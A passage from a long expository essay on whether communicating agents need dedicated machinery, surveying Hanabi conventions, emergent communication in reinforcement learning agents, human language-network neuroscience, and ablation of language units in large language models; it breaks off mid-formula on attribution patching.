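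Conventions can add meaning to moves that already have another purpose. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play.

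Players therefore ask why a teammate made a move. If someone points out a single red card, it is probably playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. In a "finesse", a player points out a teammate's red 2 before anyone has played the red 1. A player whose turn comes between theirs sees that the teammate is about to play the 2 too early, concludes that the red 1 must be in their own hand, and plays it. A hint is an explicit message, so Hanabi has something like a channel, but every play and discard is also visible and can carry information.

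Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far play departs from what the literal content of hints would predict. For each card that a player plays, they computed $\hat p_i$, the probability that the play fails given only the literal hints and the visible cards. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the convention gap over $N$ plays is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

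Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of them playable. The literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions fail only 25% of the time, the gap is 37.5 percentage points.

Human pairs from an online Hanabi community had a gap of 26.2 points. Among trained agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points for those that read earlier moves only literally to 21.7 for those with the most training in interpreting them. With a fair shuffle and no outside information, a positive gap shows that the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in ways the literal hints don't capture. It doesn't prove that the receiver understood a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

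In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) blocked certain conventional plays by trained agents, forcing them to take their next-best action. Blocking one type of play lowered the score only slightly more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the agents partly made up for it in other situations. Blocking several types together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each type alone added up to only 0.77. Similarly, if an agent has several ways to signal, an ablation study that removes one might find little effect on performance. These interventions changed the agents' choices but not their networks, so they don't show where an agent works out what a move means.

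Language models can also disagree about conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which Gemini 3 Pro pointed out two 1s in GPT 5.2's hand, expecting it to play the newer one. GPT 5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would point only to useful cards and played the older one, which lost the team its only life.

Agents can coordinate much better when they are given shared conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents using GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 12.17 points out of 25 in three-player games with an unfamiliar bot, and 22.54 when they had a published set of conventions to follow. Agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning scored 24.66 in self-play but 7.18 with the bot.

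### Why small networks leave the strong claim open

Quinn's robots show that agents can communicate without a built-in channel. Their circuit also supports the weak claim, since no neuron appears to serve communication alone. But the robots have only one signal and one response, and they need no words or model of what a partner knows. A network of four neurons also has little room for a separate part for communication, and the agents of Bernard and colleagues had only five hidden neurons each. A large network could reserve thousands of weights for working out what to tell a teammate, even if it could express the result only by moving. The larger agents that played Hanabi might have such a part, but the experiments on them measured only how they played.

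Quinn's experiment also lacked a comparable task without communication. The arena contained no obstacles, so each robot had to avoid only its partner. Adding a fixed post would provide the comparison. The robots sense only proximity, so a post close enough to saturate sensor 0 should make a robot reverse just as a signalling partner does.

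## Reinforcement learners with message actions

Researchers who train larger networks usually give the agents a communication channel from the start. The agents must work out what the signals mean while they learn the rest of the task by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting their networks according to the reward.

### Two ways to train a message

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two methods that many later experiments build on. In one of them, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is an ordinary action. At each step, a network with memory takes in what the agent sees, the messages it has just received, and its own last move and message. The network then estimates each option's Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect after choosing that option. The agent usually picks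 the option with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it explores by picking at random.

Suppose an agent chooses one of five moves and one of four messages. A network that scored every combination would need 5 × 4 = 20 outputs. Foerster and colleagues instead split the output layer into two groups, known as heads, one scoring the moves and the other scoring the messages. This takes 5 + 4 = 9 outputs, and the agent picks the best move and the best message. The heads share all the earlier layers. With separate heads, however, the network can't score a message differently depending on the move that goes with it. An agent that had to steer and grip at the same time could have two heads for the same reason, so the heads don't imply that communication is special.

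The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), does treat messages differently from moves. During training, the sender's message goes straight into the receiver's network as a number with some noise added. The message has no Q-value, and the agent doesn't select it as it selects a move. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how each connection contributed to it. In DIAL, the receiver's error can pass back along the message channel and adjust the sender's weights. After training, each message becomes a string of zeros and ones, and the agents run separately.

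A RIAL agent learns the value of a message from the reward that follows, just as it learns the value of a move. A DIAL sender also learns how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error, which it could not learn by acting. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) object in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this method in effect models several agents as one.

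Foerster and colleagues use a small game to explain why the extra information helps. The sender sees a random bit $s_1$, the receiver sees another, $s_2$, and the receiver chooses a bit $a$. The team's reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a},$$

so it wins 1 if the sum is even and loses 1 if it is odd. The receiver needs to know $s_1$ to choose well. Until the two have a code, every choice earns 0 on average, and so does every message. The sender's expected error is therefore

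$$Q(s_1, m) - \mathbb{E}[r] = 0 - 0 = 0,$$

and a RIAL sender has nothing to learn from. In DIAL, the correction that reaches the sender depends on what the receiver saw and did in that particular round, so the corrections don't cancel out.

DIAL's advantage over RIAL grew with task difficulty. In a puzzle where prisoners can communicate only through a light switch, both methods found the best strategy for three prisoners within 5,000 episodes. With four prisoners, RIAL agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another game, two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time. RIAL agents failed to learn the game, while DIAL agents developed a binary code for the digits.

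### Signals that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where an agent's behaviour changes with the messages it receives. Most of the earlier measures it reviews detect only signalling.

One study trained pairs of agents on matrix games in which they could send messages without losing reward. In a matrix game, one agent picks a row of a table and the other picks a column, and the cell where the choices meet sets each agent's reward. The rewards were random and changed every round, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. Both agents could see the whole table. One agent, chosen at random, sent a symbol, the other replied with one, and then both acted at the same time. The network had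 two shared layers, followed by separate heads for the action and the message.

To measure signalling, Lowe and colleagues used speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

It is 0 if the message gives no information about the action. With two actions, its maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which an agent would reach if it took both actions equally often and its message always identified which one it would take.

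To measure listening, they proposed the causal influence of communication. It applies the same formula to one agent's message and the *other* agent's action, but obtains the probabilities by intervention. In each test game, they substitute every message the sender could have sent and record how the probability of each receiver action changes. The score is the average over many games.

The agents seemed to be communicating. In games with two actions each, speaker consistency was about 0.2, whereas random messages scored 0.001. But when Lowe and colleagues substituted one message for another, the receiver almost always behaved as before. Causal influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of these games, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight actions each. (Their formula should give 0 when messages have no effect, but their reported minimum is the logarithm of the number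 of possible messages, so only the distance above that minimum is informative.)

They then retrained the agents under three other conditions:

| Training condition, two actions each | Speaker consistency | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 1.43 |
| Receiver gets a random message instead of the real one | 0.198 | 1.42 |
| Message head never trained | 0.171 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 1.41 |

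Scrambling the messages made them useless to the receiver, but the sender's messages still predicted its actions about as well as they did without scrambling, even when the message head kept its initial random weights. This link between messages and actions almost disappeared only when separate networks produced them. The differences in reward were within the margin of error.

The shared layers explain this pattern. For an agent to choose between two actions, its last shared layer has to represent the situations that call for each action differently. The message head takes the same layer as input, so even with random weights it will tend to produce different symbols for the two kinds of situation, and the message reveals the action as a by-product. Receivers had little reason to use the message, because they could already see the table of rewards. When Lowe and colleagues trained a classifier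 to predict an agent's action, leaving out that agent's message did not significantly change the classifier's accuracy.

If the same features drive an agent's messages and its actions, that is therefore weak evidence that it communicates with general machinery, because it may not be communicating at all. A drop in reward after researchers cut a trained agent's channel can also mislead. Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the reward can drop even if the missing messages were meaningless. This caution applies to Cope and McBurney's proposal to block messages and record the loss of reward. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second set of agents without the channel and comparing the rewards.

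### Is reward enough?

Eccles and colleagues turned signalling and listening into training targets. They used RIAL's approach, in which each agent learns from its own experience and has no access to its partner's network, and added two losses, which are scores that training tries to reduce. The signalling loss encourages a sender to raise the mutual information between its message $m$ and its history $x$,

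$$I(m; x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A sender does well if it uses all its symbols about equally often overall but chooses fairly predictably in any given situation. Maximising this quantity directly gave poor results, so Eccles and colleagues set a target for the second term instead of pushing it to zero. The listening loss compares the receiver's probabilities of acting with and without the messages in its history, and encourages a larger difference.

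Neither loss specifies what a message should mean. A sender could satisfy the first by reporting something irrelevant, and a receiver could satisfy the second by reacting badly. The losses serve only to get the agents past the chicken-and-egg problem.

Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks. In the first, the sender sees one handwritten digit, the receiver sees another, and the receiver has to give the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but can't reach it, and its partner can reach the treasure but has to search for it. The table shows how many of 50 training runs led to useful communication.

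| Extra training signal | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

These agents did act on the messages they received. In a typical run with both losses, Eccles and colleagues replaced the sender's messages with the symbol most associated with one tunnel. The receiver then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 with the original messages. But many pairs settled on crude codes. For example, the sender might report on only one tunnel, leaving the receiver to search the rest.

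In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) attribute such failures to symbols having nothing to refer to. Early messages are also random, which makes an already noisy learning problem noisier. They train each sender to compress what it sees into a message from which a decoder can reconstruct the original features. Receivers then learn from reward to use these messages. The method outperformed their baselines, although the sender learns to describe what it sees rather than to choose messages for their effect on the receiver.

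Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, argued that agents can learn to communicate without special help. They wanted methods for "generalized agents", which can't see inside their partners or assume anything about how those partners work. In their grid world, the receiver sees only its own cell and the one in front, while the sender sees the whole grid but can only send messages. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm was enough for useful communication to emerge. When the sender could send a message at every step, the receiver reached its goal much faster than without messages. The benefit shrank as messages became less frequent.

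However, besides a suitable environment, the sender had a training signal that included the receiver's estimate of future reward after reading the message. This gave the sender direct feedback on how useful the message was. Unger and Bruni acknowledge this limitation but note that many learning agents compute such an estimate anyway. Unger and Bruni also added modules to the network for composing and reading messages. Their result shows that agents can learn to communicate without a loss designed for communication, but it doesn't show that shared reward is sufficient.

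More recent experiments come closer to showing that. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained pairs of agents to forage on a small grid. There are two items, each agent can see the value of only one, and both must pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. The agents share no weights or gradients and learn only from the reward, which includes a bonus for speed. Each agent has an input encoder for messages, a common memory, and separate heads for its message and its move. Pairs succeeded in 98.7 per cent of test games.

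When an agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5 per cent. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues conclude that each agent understood its partner's code but not the one it produced. Success rose to 96.8 per cent when training included games with itself, and to 94.4 per cent when agents trained in groups of three. Sending and understanding can therefore be separate skills in one network. If agents form communication subsystems, they might form one for each skill, and a test of sending alone would miss the one for understanding.

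Learning messages from reward alone works less well on some harder tasks. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) placed two agents on a grid where each could see only nearby squares and the two had to occupy different goals. Agents that learned one-bit messages from reward succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on a 10 × 10 grid and 12.2 per cent on a 15 × 15 grid. In a second design, each agent simulated its next three steps, and a special network compressed this plan into a message. These agents succeeded 99.9 and 96.5 per cent of the time on the same two grid sizes.

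The second design could also send much more information, since its messages had eight parts with eight possible symbols each. But giving the simpler agents more symbols didn't help, and most versions with a larger message space didn't reach 1 per cent success. The contrast is some evidence against the weak claim, although the foraging agents succeeded with reward alone. The plan simulator is also less dedicated to communication than it looks, because it predicts the agent's future moves with the same action head that chooses its real ones. Only the part that compresses the plan works exclusively on messages.

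In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) gave agents built-in language modules and examples of how to describe what they saw, such as the compass direction of prey. These agents outperformed others that had to invent their own codes. The language training also adjusted the layers that process observations for choosing moves, and ablation studies suggested that it improved their representations. Learning to describe a scene may therefore help an agent act in it, which is a reason for the same parts of the network to handle both skills.

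### When asking costs a move

In most of these experiments, an agent can send a message and move in the same step. In *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022), the listening agent has to choose between moving and receiving a message. This listener has to find a goal in a maze, guided by a speaker that sees the whole maze from outside. It has five actions. Four move it in different directions, and the fifth requests a message and keeps it in place for that step.

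The speaker never moves, so asking delays only the listener. Waiting one step reduces the value of the eventual reward by about 1 per cent. A wrong turn wastes at least two steps, one out and one back, and more if the listener doesn't notice immediately. In a T-shaped maze with two junctions, a listener that could see a short way ahead learned to make about 2.06 requests per episode, close to the ideal of two. A listener that could see nothing made about 9.76, when the ideal was nine.

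Listeners that could remember earlier messages could ask anywhere in the maze, but still asked mostly at the junctions. The same network learned when to move and when to ask by comparing their effects on reward, as the agent in the two-door problem compares fetching the prize with naming the door. Other designers build in a component for part of this decision. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes systems with a gate that determines whether an agent communicates, and others that learn a graph of who should talk to whom.

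Penalizing the speaker for each message worked less well. With a fixed penalty from the start, speakers sent few messages early in training, before the pair had a code, and few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. When the penalty started at zero and rose gradually, the pairs learned, but they still sent nearly as many messages as pairs with no penalty.

Kalinowska and colleagues also compared messages sent at every step with a single message sent at the start and repeated throughout. Sending messages carried no penalty, and the listener could remember them. The best pairs reached the goal in nine steps, the fewest possible, with messages at every step, and in 12 with a single message. The five available symbols were enough to distinguish the four goals, but the agents learned to indicate only left or right and never developed separate symbols for the top and bottom of the maze. It seems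 easier to learn what a message means when the listener can act on it immediately.

### Training signals and internal parts

An agent that needs a special training signal to learn to communicate may not need a special component to do it. In Treasure Hunt, the agent's moves and messages come from two simple heads on the same memory network. Adding the losses of Eccles and colleagues doesn't change this design, because the training software computes them and the agent runs without them once training ends.

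The losses might still have led the network to set aside some of its weights for messages, and reward alone might have done the same in the foraging agents. These experiments varied the training, the channel and the messages, and measured what the agents did. To find out whether a separate part had formed, researchers would need to run an ablation test inside a trained network.

The message head is an obvious candidate for a separate part for communication, but designers put it there. Disabling it would stop an agent from sending symbols without affecting its moves, whatever the rest of the network had learned. It also serves only one channel, whereas a communication subsystem has to affect communication in any medium. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that agents can convey some information without that channel. On a harder set of games, agents trained without messages succeeded 60 per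 cent of the time if they could see each other move and 40 per cent if they couldn't. Agents that had messages but couldn't see each other succeeded 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had learned to use both routes might still signal by moving if its message head were disabled.

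## The human case for and against a dedicated system

Neuroscientists can study people whose brains have been damaged by strokes or other injuries, which is roughly equivalent to the ablation test that nobody ran on the reinforcement learners. Humans are the clearest example of general agents with specialised machinery for language, but it is harder to establish whether they also have specialised machinery for communicating.

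### Finding the language network

Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas with a localiser, a short task that the person does in a brain scanner. In the version that Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) used in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, people read ordinary sentences and lists of non-words such as "bizby" and "acworrily". The 12 items in each sentence or list appear one at a time, for 450 milliseconds each. Readers have to recognise letters in both cases, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. For each small cube of brain tissue, the researchers compare activity during the sentences with activity during the lists. Within each of several broad zones, they keep the 10 per cent of cubes that respond most strongly to sentences relative to lists.

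Researchers locate language areas separately in each person because these areas vary in position and often lie beside areas for general problem-solving. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 772 people to compare responses to sentences and to a hard memory task. In one part of the left temporal lobe, the difference between the two responses was 1.39 units when measured within the same anatomical outline for everyone, and 2.80 when measured in each person's own language-responsive tissue. Averaging across brains can therefore make a specialised area look like a general one. The tissue that responded more to sentences made up about 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter.

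This network's core is in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds to speech, writing and sign, and is active when people understand or produce language, according to Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. It shows little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what others believe. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, add that it does not respond to gestures or facial expressions. A communication subsystem would have to handle those too, so this network looks specialised for language rather than for communication in general. It also responds to the unconnected sentences used in the localiser, which nobody is addressing to the reader.

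Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) object in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* that the method is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it is selective for language. But a preference for sentences over non-words doesn't guarantee a weak response to a memory task, and Wolna and colleagues used separate scans to choose the tissue and to measure its response to sentences. Drijvers and colleagues also argue that the network appears isolated only because researchers average over many linguistic processes, and that studies of individual processes find activity across the whole brain. This objection is harder to dismiss. The evidence that these areas do little besides language is therefore stronger than the evidence that language uses only these areas. But much of the evidence for the network's selectivity comes from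 one research group, since Fedorenko is an author of all four supporting studies.

### Thinking without much language

Ivanova and colleagues tested two men, S.A. and P.R., who had lost most of the language network in the left hemisphere. Both had global aphasia, which severely impairs speaking and understanding language. In one task, they saw drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a police officer, and judged whether each event was plausible. In the other, they judged whether a sentence matched a drawing. Guessing would give about 50 per cent correct on either task.

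| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the event in the drawing plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the drawing? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

The men could still tell from drawings who was doing what to whom, but they could no longer reliably tell from sentences. When healthy people judged the same drawings in a scanner, their language areas were active. A part of the brain can therefore be active during a task without being necessary for it, so scans alone aren't enough to identify a communication subsystem.

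Fedorenko and colleagues cite other patients with severe language impairments who can do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and understand what another person believes. Some can also work out what a person means from context. Conversely, some people with brain damage struggle to reason but seem to have full command of language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that there is a double dissociation between language and thought.

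Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) argue in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* that the famous cases are the wrong ones to test. Most of those patients have lost grammar but still understand single words, and they may still be able to talk to themselves silently. S.A. and P.R., for example, each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. Patients who had also lost word meanings did badly on Baldo and colleagues' reasoning tests, but Fedorenko and colleagues point out that a large injury can also damage nearby areas that support reasoning. The famous cases are therefore good evidence that people can reason without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can reason without words. Brain scans provide some of the missing evidence, because the language areas also process word meanings and are nearly inactive during arithmetic and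 logic.

### Is language for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language serves mainly to communicate. Besides the evidence that thought doesn't need language, they point to features that make languages efficient for passing on information. Common words tend to be short, for example. Grammatically related words also tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words add up to 13 in English word order, 15 in Japanese word order, and 20 and 22 in two word orders that are rare among languages.

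The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that a system designed for communication would not be as ambiguous as language is. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity saves effort, because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know. They add that thoughts don't seem ambiguous, so a language built for thinking would have no reason to be ambiguous either.

In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull takes Chomsky's side and responds that language isn't "for" anything, although people can use it to communicate. On this view, language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself.

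Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) make a different objection in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* They accept that language areas are separable in adults, but deny that this makes thought independent of language. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. Adults who lose language to a stroke show no pronounced difficulty understanding other minds, so language may help build that ability but not be needed to keep it. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that growing up without language is harmful, but attribute much of the harm to missing a major source of information. They note that people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics and reason about causes.

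An ablation test on an adult can't settle this dispute, because it shows what the finished system needs, not what it needed to develop. The dispute is also about what language is for. Even if language is for communication, that wouldn't make the language network a communication subsystem, because something can be for communication without being necessary for it.

### A module for working out what people mean

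Sperber and Wilson's proposed module is a better candidate, since it would interpret gestures as well as speech. In their example of how it would work, Peter asks Mary whether they can trust John to defend their department on a university council, and she answers, "John is a soldier!" The question has already brought trust and following orders to mind, so the first interpretations that occur to Peter are that John is dutiful and loyal to his team. These answer his question, and he stops there without considering whether John is in the army. If Peter had asked what John does for a living, the same procedure would have led him straight to the literal meaning.

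The rival view is that people understand speakers with the same ability they use to understand any other behaviour. Sperber and Wilson once held a version of this view, and they cite the psychologist Paul Bloom as a defender. They now reject it for two main reasons. First, "we can say so much more than we can do". At any moment a person has a fairly narrow range of possible actions, which makes it easier to guess the intention behind one, but what they might mean has no such limit. Second, understanding a speaker involves thoughts about thoughts, because the speaker wants the listener to recognise an intention to inform them. Two-year-olds manage this, yet they fail standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can hold a false belief.

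The second reason depends on those tests measuring little besides mind-reading. Bendtz, Ericsson and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Differences in Indirect Speech Act Processing Found Outside the Language Network*, warn that many tests of mind-reading are really tests of communication. In one widely used test, for example, people have to interpret figurative language and irony. A child who can read minds could still fail a test that also requires communicative skill.

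Sperber and Wilson also accept that people can acquire a module through practice, as they do with reading or chess. They believe the comprehension module evolved, because its procedure is hard to discover and young children use it spontaneously. However, Lupyan and colleagues point out that language models cannot infer what speakers mean before training, and acquire this ability from text without any machinery designed for it. This supports the weak claim that a general learner can manage without a dedicated part. It is weaker evidence about children, who encounter far less language and begin communicating before they can talk.

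### Which brain areas understand a speaker?

Researchers call the ability to work out what a speaker means from their words *pragmatics*, and the ability to attribute beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. They locate the theory-of-mind network with its own localiser task. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov and colleagues (2022) compared people's brain activity when reading stories about false beliefs with their activity when reading stories about physical facts that had become false. Both kinds of story require language, so the comparison isolates thinking about minds.

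To study pragmatics, Bendtz and colleagues played people short dialogues in which the same reply could be direct or indirect. For example, "I've had a lot to do recently" is a direct reply to "Have you been busy?" but an indirect one to "Have you handed in your essay?" Indirect replies produced more activity than direct ones in both the language network and areas associated with theory of mind.

Bendtz and colleagues first tested 199 people on two pragmatic skills, judging from tone of voice whether a speaker wanted a response and adapting a description to a particular listener. They then scanned 57 of them, some with high scores and some with low. Indirect replies increased activity more in the high scorers than in the low scorers in two areas towards the back of the brain, mostly outside the language and theory-of-mind networks. Forbes Schieche, Mahal and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics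 partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, found that activity in these two areas also rises and falls together at rest, and that the strength of this link is related to pragmatic skill. Neither area was linked in this way to either network.

Activity in these two areas is the best evidence from the scans for machinery specific to communication, but it is limited. The studies used the same group of people. Forbes Schieche and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of ten kinds of non-literal language, which found activity mainly in the language and theory-of-mind networks and not in these two areas. As with the drawings, activity doesn't show that an area is necessary, and nobody in these studies had an injury in either area. The scans also didn't include a comparable task without communication.

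Möttönen, Farmer and Watkins (2016), in *Neural basis of understanding communicative actions*, avoided the complication of spoken words by showing sign language to people who didn't know it. Areas at the front of the brain became active only after the viewers learned that the movements were meant to communicate, even when they still didn't know what a sign meant. The brain therefore treats an action differently when the viewer knows it is a message. This difference could come from a part of the brain dedicated to communication, or from general machinery searching for a meaning.

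The networks involved also seem to depend on the kind of inference. Someone who says that "some" students passed usually implies that not all did. Forbes Schieche and colleagues cite a study in which such inferences used the language network but not the theory-of-mind network, though *At the heart of human communication*, the introduction to a 2025 collection of papers on the subject, cites another that found theory-of-mind involvement. *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) describes experiments in which thinking about other minds affected a brain response normally associated with word meaning. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the mind first decodes the words and then passes them to a separate module.

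Studies of children and adolescents offer some evidence for a skill that builds on theory of mind but is not identical to it. In a study that Forbes Schieche and colleagues describe, 11- and 12-year-olds were as good as 15- and 16-year-olds at judging what a listener would know, but they used that judgment less when choosing their words. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) reports that theory of mind helps children of eight or nine understand metaphors, and that they rely on it less as they get older. Practice could explain both findings. The younger adolescents may not yet have learned to apply what they know about listeners, and older children may have learned shortcuts for familiar kinds of metaphor.

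### From brains to trained agents

The language network shows that a general agent can have specialised machinery for language. It doesn't show that becoming general produces such machinery, because human brains differ from artificial networks in several ways that could encourage specialisation. People inherit a brain plan shaped by evolution. They share most of that inheritance, so billions of human brains are closer to one example than to billions of independent ones. Brains also need energy to send signals and space for connections, which favours keeping neurons that work together close to each other. A standard artificial network has no comparable constraint on using units that are far apart.

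The brain's language areas are already selective for language by the age of four, according to Fedorenko and colleagues, but nobody knows what those areas do before a child learns language. Evolution may have reserved them for language, or they may have begun as general areas that specialised through use. Lupyan and colleagues favour a role for learning, and suggest that grammar and the processing of speech sounds become separate as people gain expertise. They note that researchers have found circuits in language models that specialise in tasks such as matching verbs to nouns, although these models have no evolved language areas. If learning alone can produce this kind of separation, it could do so in other trained agents. But Lupyan and colleagues warn against close analogies between language models and people, because the models receive far more text than any person and use much more power.

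Mahowald and colleagues also expect humanlike language use to require specialised mechanisms, but they mean mechanisms that handle the rules and patterns of language. They treat using language to achieve goals in the world as a separate ability that draws on reasoning, knowledge and social skills. So their prediction could be right even if an agent has no part dedicated to communicating. Researchers can begin to test the prediction by running the same comparison of sentences and non-words on a language model, then disabling the units the comparison identifies.

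## Finding and disabling language units in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran this test with the sentences and non-words that neuroscientists use with people. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, and they treated each position in each layer's list as a unit. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all. They gave each of 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. For every unit, they calculated how much more strongly it responded to sentences than to non-words, relative to how much its responses varied. They defined the model's language units as the 1 per cent with the highest scores.

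In ten of the models, they then disabled those units by setting them to zero. Before this, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", and other models' output was just as garbled. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference, although one model wrote "lazy lamb" instead of "lazy dog". Disabling language units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, even when they made up only 0.125 per cent of a model's units (about 160 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B).

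This is only half of a double dissociation, because it doesn't show that other abilities survive. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails any task that uses words. S.A. and P.R., the two men with global aphasia, could still judge drawings, but a model that takes only text can't be tested that way.

AlKhamissi's team also borrowed localisers for demanding reasoning and theory of mind. The first compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and the second compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Disabling the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

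### Units that respond but may not matter

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the same two localisers on 11 language models and five models that also take images. They disabled the 1 per cent of units that a localiser ranked highest, and compared the damage with the damage from disabling the lowest-ranked or a random 1 per cent.

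The highest-ranked units were no more important than the others. On a set of mathematics problems, disabling the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than disabling the highest-ranked ones. On each of three theory-of-mind tests, disabling the units found with arithmetic did more harm than disabling the units found with stories about beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the localisers used too few kinds of example, with only ten stories of each type, and that the outputs of whole layers may be too coarse to separate complex skills.

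Disabling units can also mislead. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a unit's activation is seldom zero in normal use. Forcing it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Some units also have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and disturbing them makes models break down. Hanna and colleagues argue that the localiser may have picked out these outliers instead of units for language. Measuring each unit's responses relative to its usual variation reduces this risk. Disabling random units for comparison is a weaker safeguard, because a random 1 per cent would contain few of the outliers.

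Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, checked for outliers more directly. They studied 67 grammatical patterns in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of sentences for each pattern, one grammatical and one not. They searched for the relevant units using each half of the pairs separately, and the two searches shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the pattern. They then repeated the search with only grammatical sentences, labelling half of them ungrammatical. Outliers should still have turned up in both searches, but the overlap fell to about 1 per cent, the level expected by chance.

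Disabling the relevant units lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points, Mistral 12.72 and DeepSeek only 0.76, while the other four lost between about 4 and 6. Models with similar skills can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on a small set of units, so it is risky to generalise about trained agents from one model.

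### Scoring every neuron at once

A less disruptive form of ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over many texts. Activation patching instead uses the unit's activation from a closely matched prompt. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". Researchers run the model on the first prompt but give one neuron the activation it had on the second. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "is", the neuron carries information about number that affects the verb.

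Patching neurons one at a time is slow. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model, has about 1.77 million neurons in the feed-forward parts of its layers, so it would need that many runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The score for neuron $i$ is

$$\left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

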